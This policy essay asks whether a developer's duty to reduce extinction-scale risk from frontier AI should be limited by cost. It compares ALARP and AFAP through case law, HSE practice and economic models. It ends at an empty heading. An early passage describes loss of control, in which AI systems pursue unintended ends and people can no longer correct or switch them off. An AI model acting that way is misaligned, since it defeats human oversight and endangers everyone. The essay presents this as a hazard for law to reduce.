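# Should Cost Limit the Duty to Reduce Catastrophic Risk from Frontier AI?

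## The two duties and the words used for them

Safety laws rarely forbid risk altogether, so they need a rule for how far a business must go in reducing it. A cost-blind duty requires the business to reduce the risk regardless of expense. The standard wording is "as far as possible". Under a cost-balanced duty, the business weighs the burden of each safeguard against the risk it would remove, and may leave out a safeguard that costs far too much for what it achieves. The best-known wording is the British "as low as reasonably practicable". European legislators argued over the two approaches when they drafted their AI Act, and the choice matters most for the companies that train the most advanced models.

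Suppose that a developer, the company that trains an AI model, is about to release a new one. A filter checks each conversation and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The developer's engineers propose a second filter, to be built by a separate team, which would catch some of the requests that the first one misses. Running it would cost 300 million dollars a year. Under a cost-blind duty, the developer must add the filter because its engineers can build it and it would lower the risk. Under a cost-balanced duty, the developer may weigh the 300 million dollars against the reduction in risk. The British version lets it decline to run the filter only if it can show that the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

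Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train them with very large amounts of data and computing power, and the models can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The hazards at issue are extinction-scale, meaning that at worst they could kill all or nearly all people. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act towards ends that nobody intended and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Another is an engineered pandemic, in which someone uses a model to help make and release a pathogen more dangerous than those found in nature.

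### ALARP and gross disproportion

The cost-balanced duty took its standard form in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. A timberman at Marine Colliery had died when an unsupported side of an underground roadway gave way, and the claim was brought against the mine's owner. Under the Coal Mines Act 1911, the owner had an absolute duty to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to the legal charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), the owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

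Lord Justice Asquith held that those words required less than everything physically possible. The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". An owner who could show a gross disproportion between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice, had met the burden. Asquith also required the owner to weigh them before any accident, which the Coal Board had not done, according to the encyclopedia entry *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

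Risk specialists call the resulting standard ALARP, from "as low as reasonably practicable". British statutes more often use "so far as is reasonably practicable", and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, applies the same test to both. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a business adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that ALARP instead starts from a presumption that the business will take the measure, and the business must do so unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Because the disproportion must be gross, the duty can include a safeguard whose estimated costs exceed its benefits.

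HSE gives two easy examples. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. HSE offers no formula for the cases in between, but its inspectors use rough disproportion factors, by which they multiply the benefit before comparing it with the cost. Lord Justice Tucker remarked in *Edwards* that cost carries less weight as the risk increases. HSE infers, in its principles for inspectors, that when the risk is high, the cost of a safety measure should have to exceed the benefit by a larger margin before a business may refuse it.

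The developer would first estimate how much risk the second filter removes. This is difficult because a second team's filter might miss much of what the first one misses. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988; revised in 1992) mentions software experiments in which designers working independently on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. The developer would then add up the cost of building, running and maintaining the filter, including any lost output, and subtract any savings. Finally, it would compare this net cost with the benefit of the reduced risk. A cost somewhat above the benefit would not excuse the developer from adding the filter.

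The burden of proof stays with the business. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a trade press article, points out that *Edwards* was a civil claim for injury and predates the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which HSE now enforces. But in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories* (1990), the House of Lords put the burden on the defendant under the 1974 Act as well, and treated the likelihood of the risk as something to weigh against the means of eliminating it, including their cost.

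The burden of proof matters most when nobody can measure the risk well, and extinction-scale hazards are an extreme case. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, an HSE note for inspectors of hazardous installations, invokes the precautionary principle when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the chance is remote, and the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out a safety measure with confidence. Under that approach, a developer could not refuse a plausible safeguard merely because it did not know how much good the safeguard would do.

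ALARP still does not require every possible control, and HSE lists the belief that inspectors can insist on all of them as a common fallacy about the test. In most cases, inspectors compare what a business does with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that HSE has already recognised as satisfying the law, without weighing costs. A new technology may have no such practice, in which case the business has to work from first principles. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical plants and since withdrawn, reduced that exercise to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" If several measures pass the test, the business must choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk, even if a weaker one is much cheaper.

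### The three regions of risk

Only part of the British system involves weighing cost against risk. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE responded with its document on nuclear power stations, and regulators have since applied the approach to other major industrial hazards.

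The approach starts from a distinction between tolerating a risk and accepting it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it stands. People who tolerate one live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and want it reduced further when that becomes possible. HSE accordingly divides risks into three regions:

- *Unacceptable.* Above a certain level, the tolerability limit, no ordinary benefit justifies the activity. The operator must bring the risk down or stop.
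- *Tolerable if ALARP.* Below the limit, the operator may carry on provided that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Just under the limit it must spend up to the point of gross disproportion. Further down, it owes proportionately less.
- *Broadly acceptable.* At the bottom the risk is negligible beside the others that people run, and the regulator need not press for more. HSE's example of a risk that people treat as negligible is death by lightning, with odds of about one in ten million a year.

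Under the British model, a business cannot cite expense as a reason to leave an intolerable risk in place. HSE describes basic requirements that an employer must meet "at all costs", even if meeting them would put it out of business, and in its guidance for chemical plants it called for action on intolerable risks "almost irrespective of cost". ALARP applies once the risk is below the intolerable level. The developer in the example could therefore argue that a second filter was too expensive only if its model, with the safeguards already in place, posed a risk below that level.

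Where to draw the limit is as much a political question as a technical one. HSE wrote that the people who have to bear the risk, with the best technical advice available, should make the final judgements about whether it is tolerable, rather than experts alone. The model is also less developed for disasters than for individual deaths. HSE asks businesses to give extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, reasoning that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. Yet HSE conceded in its chemical-plant guidance that Britain had adopted no criteria for such "societal risk" beyond those in a single HSE policy document of 2001. An extinction-scale hazard is far larger than the accidents HSE had in mind.

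Parts of this framework are under revision. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), by an independent taskforce under John Fingleton, recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk to give ALARP a clear benchmark. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, links one of the taskforce's recommendations to the gross disproportion test and expects effects well beyond the nuclear industry. The government promised in *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* to finish the reforms by the end of 2027. However, Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported at the end of September that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. HSE is also reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but HSE (2025) says it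 does not intend to change the principles of the tolerability framework.

### AFAP, and a wording in between

The standard cost-blind wording comes from European Union product law, which requires makers of medical devices to reduce risks "as far as possible", or AFAP. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, trace how strictly the European Commission has read it. In 2010 the Commission objected to the risk-management standard for devices, EN ISO 14971, because it treated AFAP as equivalent to ALARP. The 2012 edition then specified that manufacturers must reduce all risks as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The current device regulation, from 2017, limits the duty to reductions that can be made "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, the manufacturer of an electrosurgical unit,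 which cuts tissue with an electric current, need not make the unit safer by lowering its power until it no longer works. But if better insulation would reduce the danger and leave the unit just as useful, the manufacturer could not, on the Commission's reading, refuse to add it because of the price.

The wording of a rule does not settle which duty a business has. British regulations on major chemical accidents require operators to take "all measures necessary", which sounds at least as strict as AFAP, but HSE interprets the phrase as equivalent to ALARP. Two authorities have thus interpreted similarly strict language and disagreed about whether cost can limit the duty. Anyone drafting a duty for frontier AI would do well to state explicitly whether it can.

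"As far as technically feasible" falls between the two. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed it for the AI Act to replace the AFAP wording in the Commission's draft. A measure is technically feasible if someone can carry it out with available knowledge and tools, whatever it costs. Read literally, the phrase would let a developer omit a safeguard because nobody yet knows how to build it, but not because it is expensive. AFAP might allow neither excuse, since a developer that cannot make a model safe can usually still decline to release it.

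Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the Parliament's text a reading more favorable to developers. The test in the same provision was whether the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all the safeguards, could be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and they take the word "reasonably" to invite cost-benefit analysis. If they are right, the Parliament's version was closer to ALARP than its reference to feasibility suggests. They also argue that a developer might adopt every feasible safeguard and still have a system whose risk is intolerable relative to its benefits. A duty based on feasibility therefore also needs something like the tolerability limit.

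### Four things called cost

The second filter would cost the developer 300 million dollars a year. It might also turn away vaccine researchers with legitimate questions, and it would create a store of flagged conversations that a thief could search for dangerous ideas. It might slow the product while a rival sells a faster one. People call all of these costs, but a duty may apply regardless of some of them and not others.

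The money a measure would cost the developer counts under ALARP but not, on the Commission's reading, under AFAP. Even under ALARP, however, HSE disregards whether a business can afford a measure and whether a particular project is financially viable, because it wants a level playing field. The nuclear regulator, ONR, also holds every business to the same standard regardless of size or resources. A start-up with little cash could therefore argue that the filter costs too much for the risk it removes, but not that the company can't afford it.

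AFAP is not simply a stricter ALARP, because it takes more direct account of benefits lost to the public. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of a speed limit of 5 kilometres an hour, which would save lives but destroy most of the value of driving. European device law takes account of that sort of loss through its benefit-risk qualifier, although it ignores the manufacturer's costs. Under ALARP, HSE's principles define the sacrifice as what the business itself incurs, so a loss to the public counts directly only where it is also a loss to the business. Society weighs the benefits of an activity mainly at an earlier stage, when it decides whether to tolerate the risk at all.

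Financial cost can also be hard to separate from public benefit. International guidance on device safety, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino quote, says that the expense of a safeguard can keep a device off the market, so that patients go without it. A manufacturer that may not cite its own expense could try to cite the patients' loss instead. The guidance warns against using economic practicability to justify unnecessary risk, but a court would still have to decide whether the manufacturer's argument about patients was sincere or a pretext. Developers of AI models could make the same argument by saying that a higher price would deprive users of benefits.

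New risks created by a safeguard belong in the calculation under either duty. HSE distinguishes two situations. If a factory's extractor fan blows fumes away from the workers and towards the neighbours, the hazard is the same, and the harm to the neighbours reduces the fan's benefit. If scaffolders have to work at height to put up a screen that protects passers-by from falling objects, the risk of falling is a different hazard, which the employer must control separately. If that risk, even when properly controlled, is greater than the one the screen prevents, the employer should not put up the screen. A cost-blind duty leads to the same result, because the duty is to reduce risk, and a safeguard that adds more risk than it removes fails to do so. The filter's store of flagged conversations raises this problem, as would a test in which the developer's staff get a model to produce the instructions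 they fear.

Ground lost to competitors is the hardest to classify because it combines a financial loss with a claim about risk. A developer that delays a release loses sales, but it may also argue that a less careful rival will take the lead and leave the world in more danger. That argument resembles the case of the fumes, except that the harm depends on what another company does. Under HSE's note for inspectors of hazardous installations, risk that a measure transfers to other people counts only to the extent that the business controls it. A developer does not control its rivals, so the argument would probably carry little weight under ALARP as British inspectors now apply it. A legislature could write a different rule for AI, but it would first have to consider how many of the rivals owe the same duty, because a law that binds every serious competitor removes most of the advantage that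 a careless one could gain.

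## The case for weighing cost, and what it demands when the harm is extinction

A developer can nearly always make a model a little safer by running another round of tests, paying another outside team to attack it, or delaying the release by another month. At some point it has to stop, and the case for a duty that weighs cost starts from that fact. Fraser and Bello y Villarino argue that a business can always add one more measure against an AI system's risks, and that a duty that ignores cost gives it no principled place to stop.

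Businesses with a duty to reduce risk regardless of cost still stop at some point, and they may hide their reasons. After the 2012 medical device standard ruled out economic considerations, the industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported uncertainty about when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk and start selling. Some consultants advised manufacturers who wanted to consider economics to do so in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict wording encourages firms to weigh cost privately while pretending to ignore it. An industry paper and some consultants' advice are thin evidence of how manufacturers behaved, and they don't show that devices became more dangerous, but they make it plausible that businesses will still consider cost when they aren't allowed to admit it.

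If developers will weigh cost either way, a regulator is better off being able to see their reasoning. When a developer rejects the second filter because it costs 300 million dollars a year and would catch very few extra requests, the regulator can dispute both claims. It would have much less to examine if the developer reported only that it had done everything possible. Courts have long weighed precautions in a similar way. In common-law negligence cases, judges consider how likely and how severe the harm was, what the precaution would cost, and how far it would spoil a useful activity. They rarely do this with numbers, and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion in either direction.

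Fraser and Bello y Villarino also point out that the AI systems with the most social value, such as those that help hospitals decide which patients to treat first, may be the riskiest, because they are used where mistakes matter most. An expensive duty could therefore place the greatest burden on the systems people most want.

Money and skilled staff are limited too. A developer may have only twenty people who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and if it is told to do everything possible, it still has to decide where to put them first. HSE notes that cost-benefit analysis can help a business choose between ways of reducing risk. This is a good reason to measure cost but a weaker one to let cost limit the duty, because a law that ignored cost could still allow a developer to start with the cheapest and most effective safeguards, as long as it went on to the rest.

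A business doing its own weighing may favour itself, since it gains from a low estimate of the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this is a strong objection, but answer that the law need not give cost and risk equal weight. It can require businesses to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, and regulators and affected people can help decide what counts as acceptable. The two authors think ALARP already favours caution because its margin can widen as the risk grows, which suits AI and its small chances of very grave harm.

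However, they were writing about the systems that the draft AI Act called high-risk, such as those that affect access to jobs, education and public services. These systems can seriously harm many people, but nobody expects them to cause human extinction. Most of their reasons for weighing cost also apply to frontier models, but we need a separate argument to establish whether the weighing still works when the worst outcome is extinction.

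*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes a brief case for weighing cost. The paper is about the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, Feakins and colleagues write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so an assessor could not distinguish a model with a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone from one with a 1 in a trillion chance. They suggest that the ALARP principle, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", eases the problem, because a developer could still deploy a system once the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate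 to the improvement.

That does not follow as stated. If the harm is infinite, the smallest reduction in its probability has infinite value, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP would then require the same as a duty that ignores cost. ALARP can help only if the assessor puts a finite figure on extinction, or judges directly whether the next safeguard is worth having, without multiplying probability by harm. The assessor can easily get a finite figure by multiplying the number of people alive by the value that governments place on preventing a death, but this leaves out future generations, so it is too low for anyone who cares about them.

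### The disproportion factor

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the test of gross disproportion as a division. A business need not take a safety measure if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit is the money value of the deaths, injuries, illness and other damage that the measure would prevent, weighted by the probability of the accident. A factor of 1 would make the test an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and HSE's factors go up from there.

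The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to choose the factor, and inspectors rely on rules of thumb. Nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE submitted to the Sizewell inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. An employer might therefore have to spend up to £3 million on a measure that would bring workers a benefit worth £1 million.

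HSE illustrates the calculation with a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40 and hurt another 300 less badly. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values of £1,336,800 per death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely in such a case, so the operator might have to spend up to 10 times that, or about £93,000. The figure is small because the chance of an explosion over the plant's whole life is only 1 in 4,000.

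HSE also usually requires a business to show how the result of this arithmetic changes when its assumptions change. It expects that some inputs may be wrong by a factor of three or more. Suppose the disproportion factor is 10 and a measure appears to cost 20 times its benefit. If the true benefit could be three times the estimate, the true ratio could be below 7, which is under 10, so HSE would not regard the calculation as a compelling reason to refuse the measure.

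### Four measures against extinction

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to build a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction. American agencies value each life at roughly $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. At that value, the world's 8 billion lives come to $80 quadrillion, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 trillion.

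The developer can tighten its security so that nobody steals the model, delay the release by six months for more testing, remove a dangerous capability, or choose not to build the model.

| Measure | Cost to the developer | Extinction risk removed | Value of that reduction | Cost per expected death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Tighter security | $0.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $2,500 |
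| B. Six-month delay | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $12,500 |
| C. Removing a capability | $30 billion | 2 in 10,000 | $16 trillion | $18,750 |
| D. Not building the model | $200 billion | 1 in 1,000 (all of it) | $80 trillion | $25,000 |

Security ranks first in the last column, so a developer that could afford only one measure would start there. But the duty requires all four, even with a disproportion factor of 1, because even not building, the worst value of the four, has a benefit 400 times its cost. Not building also leaves the least risk, so under British practice the developer may not build the model, provided that the law treats not building as a safeguard at all. In that case, a duty designed to take cost into account produces the same result as one that ignores it.

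Few of the assumptions about money affect this result. If the developer adopts the first three measures and their effects add up, a risk of 6.9 in 10,000 remains. Removing it is worth about 55 trillion dollars and costs at most 200 billion. The value placed on a life also makes little difference, since it would have to fall below 25,000 dollars before the benefit of not building dropped below its cost.

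The probability matters far more. The benefit of not building is the total risk multiplied by $80 quadrillion, which equals the $200 billion cost when the risk is 1 in 400,000. If the factor is 1, the developer may build when the risk is below that level, but a factor of 10 lowers the cut-off to 1 in 4 million.

If each of the other measures still removes the same share of the total risk, then with a factor of 1 the developer no longer has to remove the capability once the estimated risk falls below about 1 in 533,000. It no longer owes the delay below 1 in 800,000, or the security below 1 in 4 million. So a tenfold drop in the estimated risk is enough to take the developer from having to abandon the model to owing none of the four measures.

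Nobody can estimate the risk to within a factor of ten. An engineer at a chemical plant can work from the failure rates of valves and the history of similar plants, but there is no record of extinctions caused by AI to work from. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those answers are opinions, and they concern AI as a whole rather than a single model. Even so, 5 percent is 20,000 times the threshold below which the developer in the example could build. A sceptic could reasonably put the risk from one model far below that threshold.

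The disproportion factor matters little compared with the estimate of the risk. Raising the factor from 1 to 10 shifts the cut-off tenfold, while informed people may disagree about the risk by a factor of thousands. A dispute over whether the developer may build would therefore be almost entirely about the probability, and the developer would usually make the first estimate.

HSE's rule on uncertain inputs would make it harder for the developer to rely on a low estimate. If its best estimate could credibly be a thousand times too low, the developer would have to show that not building was grossly disproportionate even at the higher figure. With a factor of 10, its own estimate would have to be below 1 in 4 billion. A regulator who applied the rule strictly could stop almost any frontier model that worried credible experts, while one who accepted the developer's best estimate might stop none.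 The 1 in 1,000 risk might also lie above the tolerability limit, in which case British inspectors would not weigh the cost at all.

The example assumes that no rival builds a similar model, and it counts only the developer's own losses, as HSE does. Changing either assumption could favour the developer. If the public's losses counted too, the total cost of not building would have to exceed 80 trillion dollars, more than two and a half times the annual output of the United States, to change the answer at a factor of 1. That is a lot for one model to be worth, but some economists think that AI as a whole could be worth more.

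### What a whole society should spend

Jones's 2025 paper estimates how much a country, rather than a company, should spend to make advanced AI less dangerous, assuming that people will develop it. If a life is worth 10 million dollars, a person should be willing to pay 100,000 dollars to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, which is more than annual American output per person, about 85,000 dollars. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of a year's output in response to a Covid-19 mortality risk of around 0.3 percent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

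Willingness to pay is only half of the problem, since the money has to achieve something. In Jones's model, people spend for a number of years, after which extinction either happens or does not. The risk they face depends on their spending, *x*:

risk(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if people spend nothing, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α measures how effective the money is. Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. People should stop spending when they would value another dollar of ordinary consumption more than the safety it could buy.

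In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1 percent risk that arrives in ten years. He assumes that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When he changes one assumption at a time, the best spending level ranges from 5.9 percent of GDP, if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5 percent, if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one.

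Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between zero and 2 percent and varying the other main assumptions widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs, so he concludes that spending 1 percent of GDP a year is usually justified. Gilson (2026), reporting on the work for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent at more than 310 billion dollars a year and quotes Jones as calling the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

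In a third of the runs, though, the best amount was zero. These were mostly cases where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. The proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, and he had no data to base them on. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, average spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs with no spending fell to about 13 percent. His result shows that a wide variety of assumptions supports heavy spending, but not that heavy spending has a 65 percent chance of being worthwhile.

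Jones finds that people should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1 percent and his other baseline assumptions hold, yet the developer in the worked example owed every measure at that same risk. The difference comes mostly from the cost of safety. In Jones's baseline, spending a year of American GDP, or about 31 trillion dollars, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At that average price, removing a risk of 1 in 10,000 costs more than a trillion dollars, whereas the six-month delay in the example removes the same risk for 10 billion. Jones also weighs American spending against American lives, while in the example one company's costs are weighed against everyone's lives.

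A cost-balanced duty therefore depends on the cost of safeguards as well as the size of the threat. A developer could face a frightening risk and still owe nothing, because no available safeguard did enough to justify its cost. Experiments can help somewhat in estimating how much a safeguard does. A developer can measure how often a second filter catches requests that the first missed, even if it cannot measure how many of those requests would have led to a catastrophe.

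A company also has less reason than a country to pay for safeguards, because it bears their full cost while nearly all of the benefit goes to other people. According to Gilson, Jones describes the AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is sensible for itself and all end up worse off. Each keeps racing because it expects the danger to arrive whether or not it slows down. This supports imposing some duty, but either duty would give a reluctant company a legal reason to spend.

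### How much risk growth could justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones included the benefits that the worked example leaves out. He supposed that AI could raise economic growth to 10 percent a year, but that each year of using it carried a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He then asked how long people should keep using it.

Whether to continue with AI depends on the value of a year of life relative to a year of consumption. In the United States the ratio is about six, because a year of life is worth around 250,000 dollars and average annual consumption is around 40,000. One more year of AI carries a 1 percent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, an expected loss of 6 percent of consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so people should continue. As they become richer, however, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. They should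 stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon they reach that point depends on the utility function, which describes how much better off people are with more income. Under a logarithmic function, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, during which their consumption grows 55-fold and they face a one-in-three chance of extinction. Other standard functions assume that extra income loses its value faster, so that even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount of well-being. Under one of these, people should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Under a more cautious one, they should accept a total risk of 2 percent.

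Jones's 2025 slides describe a version where the whole risk comes at once. In that version, the more cautious functions give a limit of 2 percent or less, but the limit rises to about 25 percent if AI would also halve death rates from other causes. It rises because people who expect to die of cancer or heart disease would be exchanging one risk of death for another, and because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra possessions do.

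These results are sensitive to the assumed risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the expected loss at the outset is 12 percent of consumption, more than the 10 percent gain, and people should stop at once under all three functions. Jones calls both of his annual figures "completely made up". The gap between a limit of one in three and a limit of 2 percent comes from different assumptions about the value of wealth, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on how dangerous AI was. Choosing between those assumptions is a political judgement, and a developer's safety engineers have no special authority to make it.

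Jones's two papers are compatible because they concern different decisions. A person who would accept a large risk in return for rapid growth still has good reason to want the same growth with less risk. In the example, tighter security costs $0.2 billion and hardly delays anyone's benefits, so even someone who accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction should want it. The benefits of AI are an argument for building it, but a much weaker argument for skipping cheap safeguards.

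### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

In the calculations so far, the worst loss has a fixed size. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) derived what is known as the dismal theorem for the case where nobody can set a limit on that loss.

Scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, because they must infer it from limited evidence. An economist who accounts for that uncertainty has to average over many possible climates, including some very sensitive ones. Averaging makes extreme outcomes more likely than they would be under a single best guess, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. More evidence helps, but Weitzman argued that it does not remove the fat tail.

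A cost-benefit analysis could justify any amount of spending if the harm grows faster than its probability shrinks. Suppose that a loss of 1 billion dollars has a 1 in 10 chance, and that each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely. The first possibility adds 100 million dollars to the expected loss, the next adds 200 million, the next 400 million, and so on without end, so the total has no finite value. If each tenfold increase in the loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite. An analyst can always get a finite answer by cutting the series off somewhere, but the answer then depends on where the cut is.

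The theorem does not strictly apply to the developer in the example, because the calculation caps the loss at 80 quadrillion dollars. But the cap is a choice, and anyone who counts future generations would raise it. Weitzman's point about averaging applies directly. Suppose a regulator is 99 percent sure that a model poses no extinction risk, and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the risk is 1 in 1,000. The average risk is 1 in 100,000, four times the level at which the developer becomes free to build with a factor of 1. To permit the model, the regulator would have to be more than 99.75 percent sure that it was harmless. Few people could honestly claim that much confidence about a new technology they do not fully understand.

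The economist William Nordhaus criticised the theorem, and Weitzman replied in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

A more general objection applies to all such reasoning, with or without fat tails. If the possible harm is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, and people make enormous sacrifices to prevent something that will almost certainly never happen. Philosophers call this fanaticism. With a factor of 10, the developer in the example would have to give up 200 billion dollars to remove a risk just above 1 in 4 million. That is about each person's chance of being killed by lightning over two and a half years, and HSE treats the yearly risk from lightning as negligible.

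Small probabilities are also easy to invent, and they can support either side. A developer might reply that its model would help scientists stop an engineered pandemic, and that not building it would raise the risk of extinction by 1 in 4 million. If so, the benefit of not building it disappears. The decision about 200 billion dollars would then depend on the difference between two numbers that nobody could check.

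The objection is much weaker at 1 in 1,000, a risk that most people would refuse to accept on an ordinary journey. A small probability can't be the whole problem either. HSE's chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding each year, and regulators routinely count risks of that size because engineers can support them with evidence. A legislature could respond to the objection by requiring a plausible account of how the model could cause the harm, and some evidence that the model has the abilities involved, before counting the risk.

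A simpler response would be to ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as 1 in a million. That would spare developers from answering far-fetched scenarios, but it would also allow a thousand separate releases that each carry a risk just under the cut-off, for a combined risk of nearly 1 in 1,000.

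## Arguments for a duty that cost cannot limit

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction, a duty limited by cost already requires a developer that weighs cost honestly to abandon it, so a duty that cost cannot limit would change little. The two duties lead to different results when the estimated risk is very low, or when informed people's estimates differ by a factor of thousands. The arguments for a duty that cost cannot limit are therefore mostly about who makes the estimate, who bears the risk, and what happens if the estimate is wrong. In a case about ordinary workplaces, European lawyers argued over whether cost may limit a safety duty.

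### *Commission v United Kingdom*

In 1989 the European Community adopted a directive that placed a general duty on employers to keep their workers safe and healthy "in every aspect related to the work". Its preamble described worker safety as "an objective which should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". Earlier directives had contained the British phrase "reasonably practicable", according to ETUI-REHS, a trade-union research institute. Britain and Ireland asked for the phrase again during the negotiations, but the other governments refused. Britain nevertheless kept its 1974 Act, under which employers must ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable".

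The European Commission complained about British workplace safety law in 1997 and sued in 2005. According to the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), the Commission argued that an employer should be responsible for any harm to its workers unless the cause was exceptional and beyond its control. British law instead let the employer avoid responsibility by proving that prevention would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Commission thought this plainly contrary to the preamble of the European workplace safety directive, because it took account of cost.

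Britain replied that the directive required a safe workplace, not a risk-free one, and that its defence was narrow. Its courts judged each case objectively, without considering the employer's financial position. This only partly answered the objection, because a court could still ask whether a safeguard was worth its cost. Still, a test weighted heavily towards safety arguably does not subordinate safety to money, so the preamble left some room for Britain's defence.

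Britain also pointed to its low accident rate. ETUI-REHS's *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, published before the judgment, objected that the figures covered only deaths and injuries causing at least three days' absence. It added that HSE's own research put such injuries at about three times the number employers reported. But the institute warned against giving one clause much credit or blame for a country's whole safety record, so the statistics are weak evidence for either side.

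Paolo Mengozzi, an Advocate General, gave the Court a non-binding opinion before it ruled, and *Being reasonable* (McDonald, 2007) quotes the main passages. Mengozzi thought the proper test was whether it was "technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". The British test also weighed costs, even when the employer could have eliminated the risk. He considered this incompatible with the directive's general duty, which seemed to him to put the individual worker before the business. He held this view even assuming that the weighing would rarely favour the employer. However, he advised the Court to dismiss the action, because he rejected the claim on which the Commission had built its case, that employers must be liable without fault.

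The Court dismissed the Commission's case in June 2007. It agreed that the directive did not require liability without fault, then considered how much the duty demanded. The Commission had called the duty absolute, but admitted that a workplace need not be free of risk and that an employer might find some risks too small to need any measures. The Court could not tell from this what the Commission thought the duty required, so it held that the Commission, which had to prove its case, had not shown that the British clause fell short.

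The Court therefore never decided whether cost may limit a safety duty, and it neither adopted nor rejected Mengozzi's test of technical feasibility. It said only that the Commission had not proved an infringement, though Mondaq's *VE Day For Reasonable Practicability* (2007) called the result an endorsement of the British approach. In *The Oracle has spoken*, Stewart (2007) thought it was still an open question how judges should read "reasonably practicable" in British regulations that implement European directives. Ireland had kept the phrase but redefined it to match the directive's narrow exception for events beyond the employer's control.

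Anyone drafting a cost-blind duty for AI could face the same difficulty as the Commission. If the duty requires neither zero risk nor a weighing of cost against risk, its drafters have to specify what it does require. Mengozzi had an answer, but the Commission had not argued for it.

### A loss that nobody can put right

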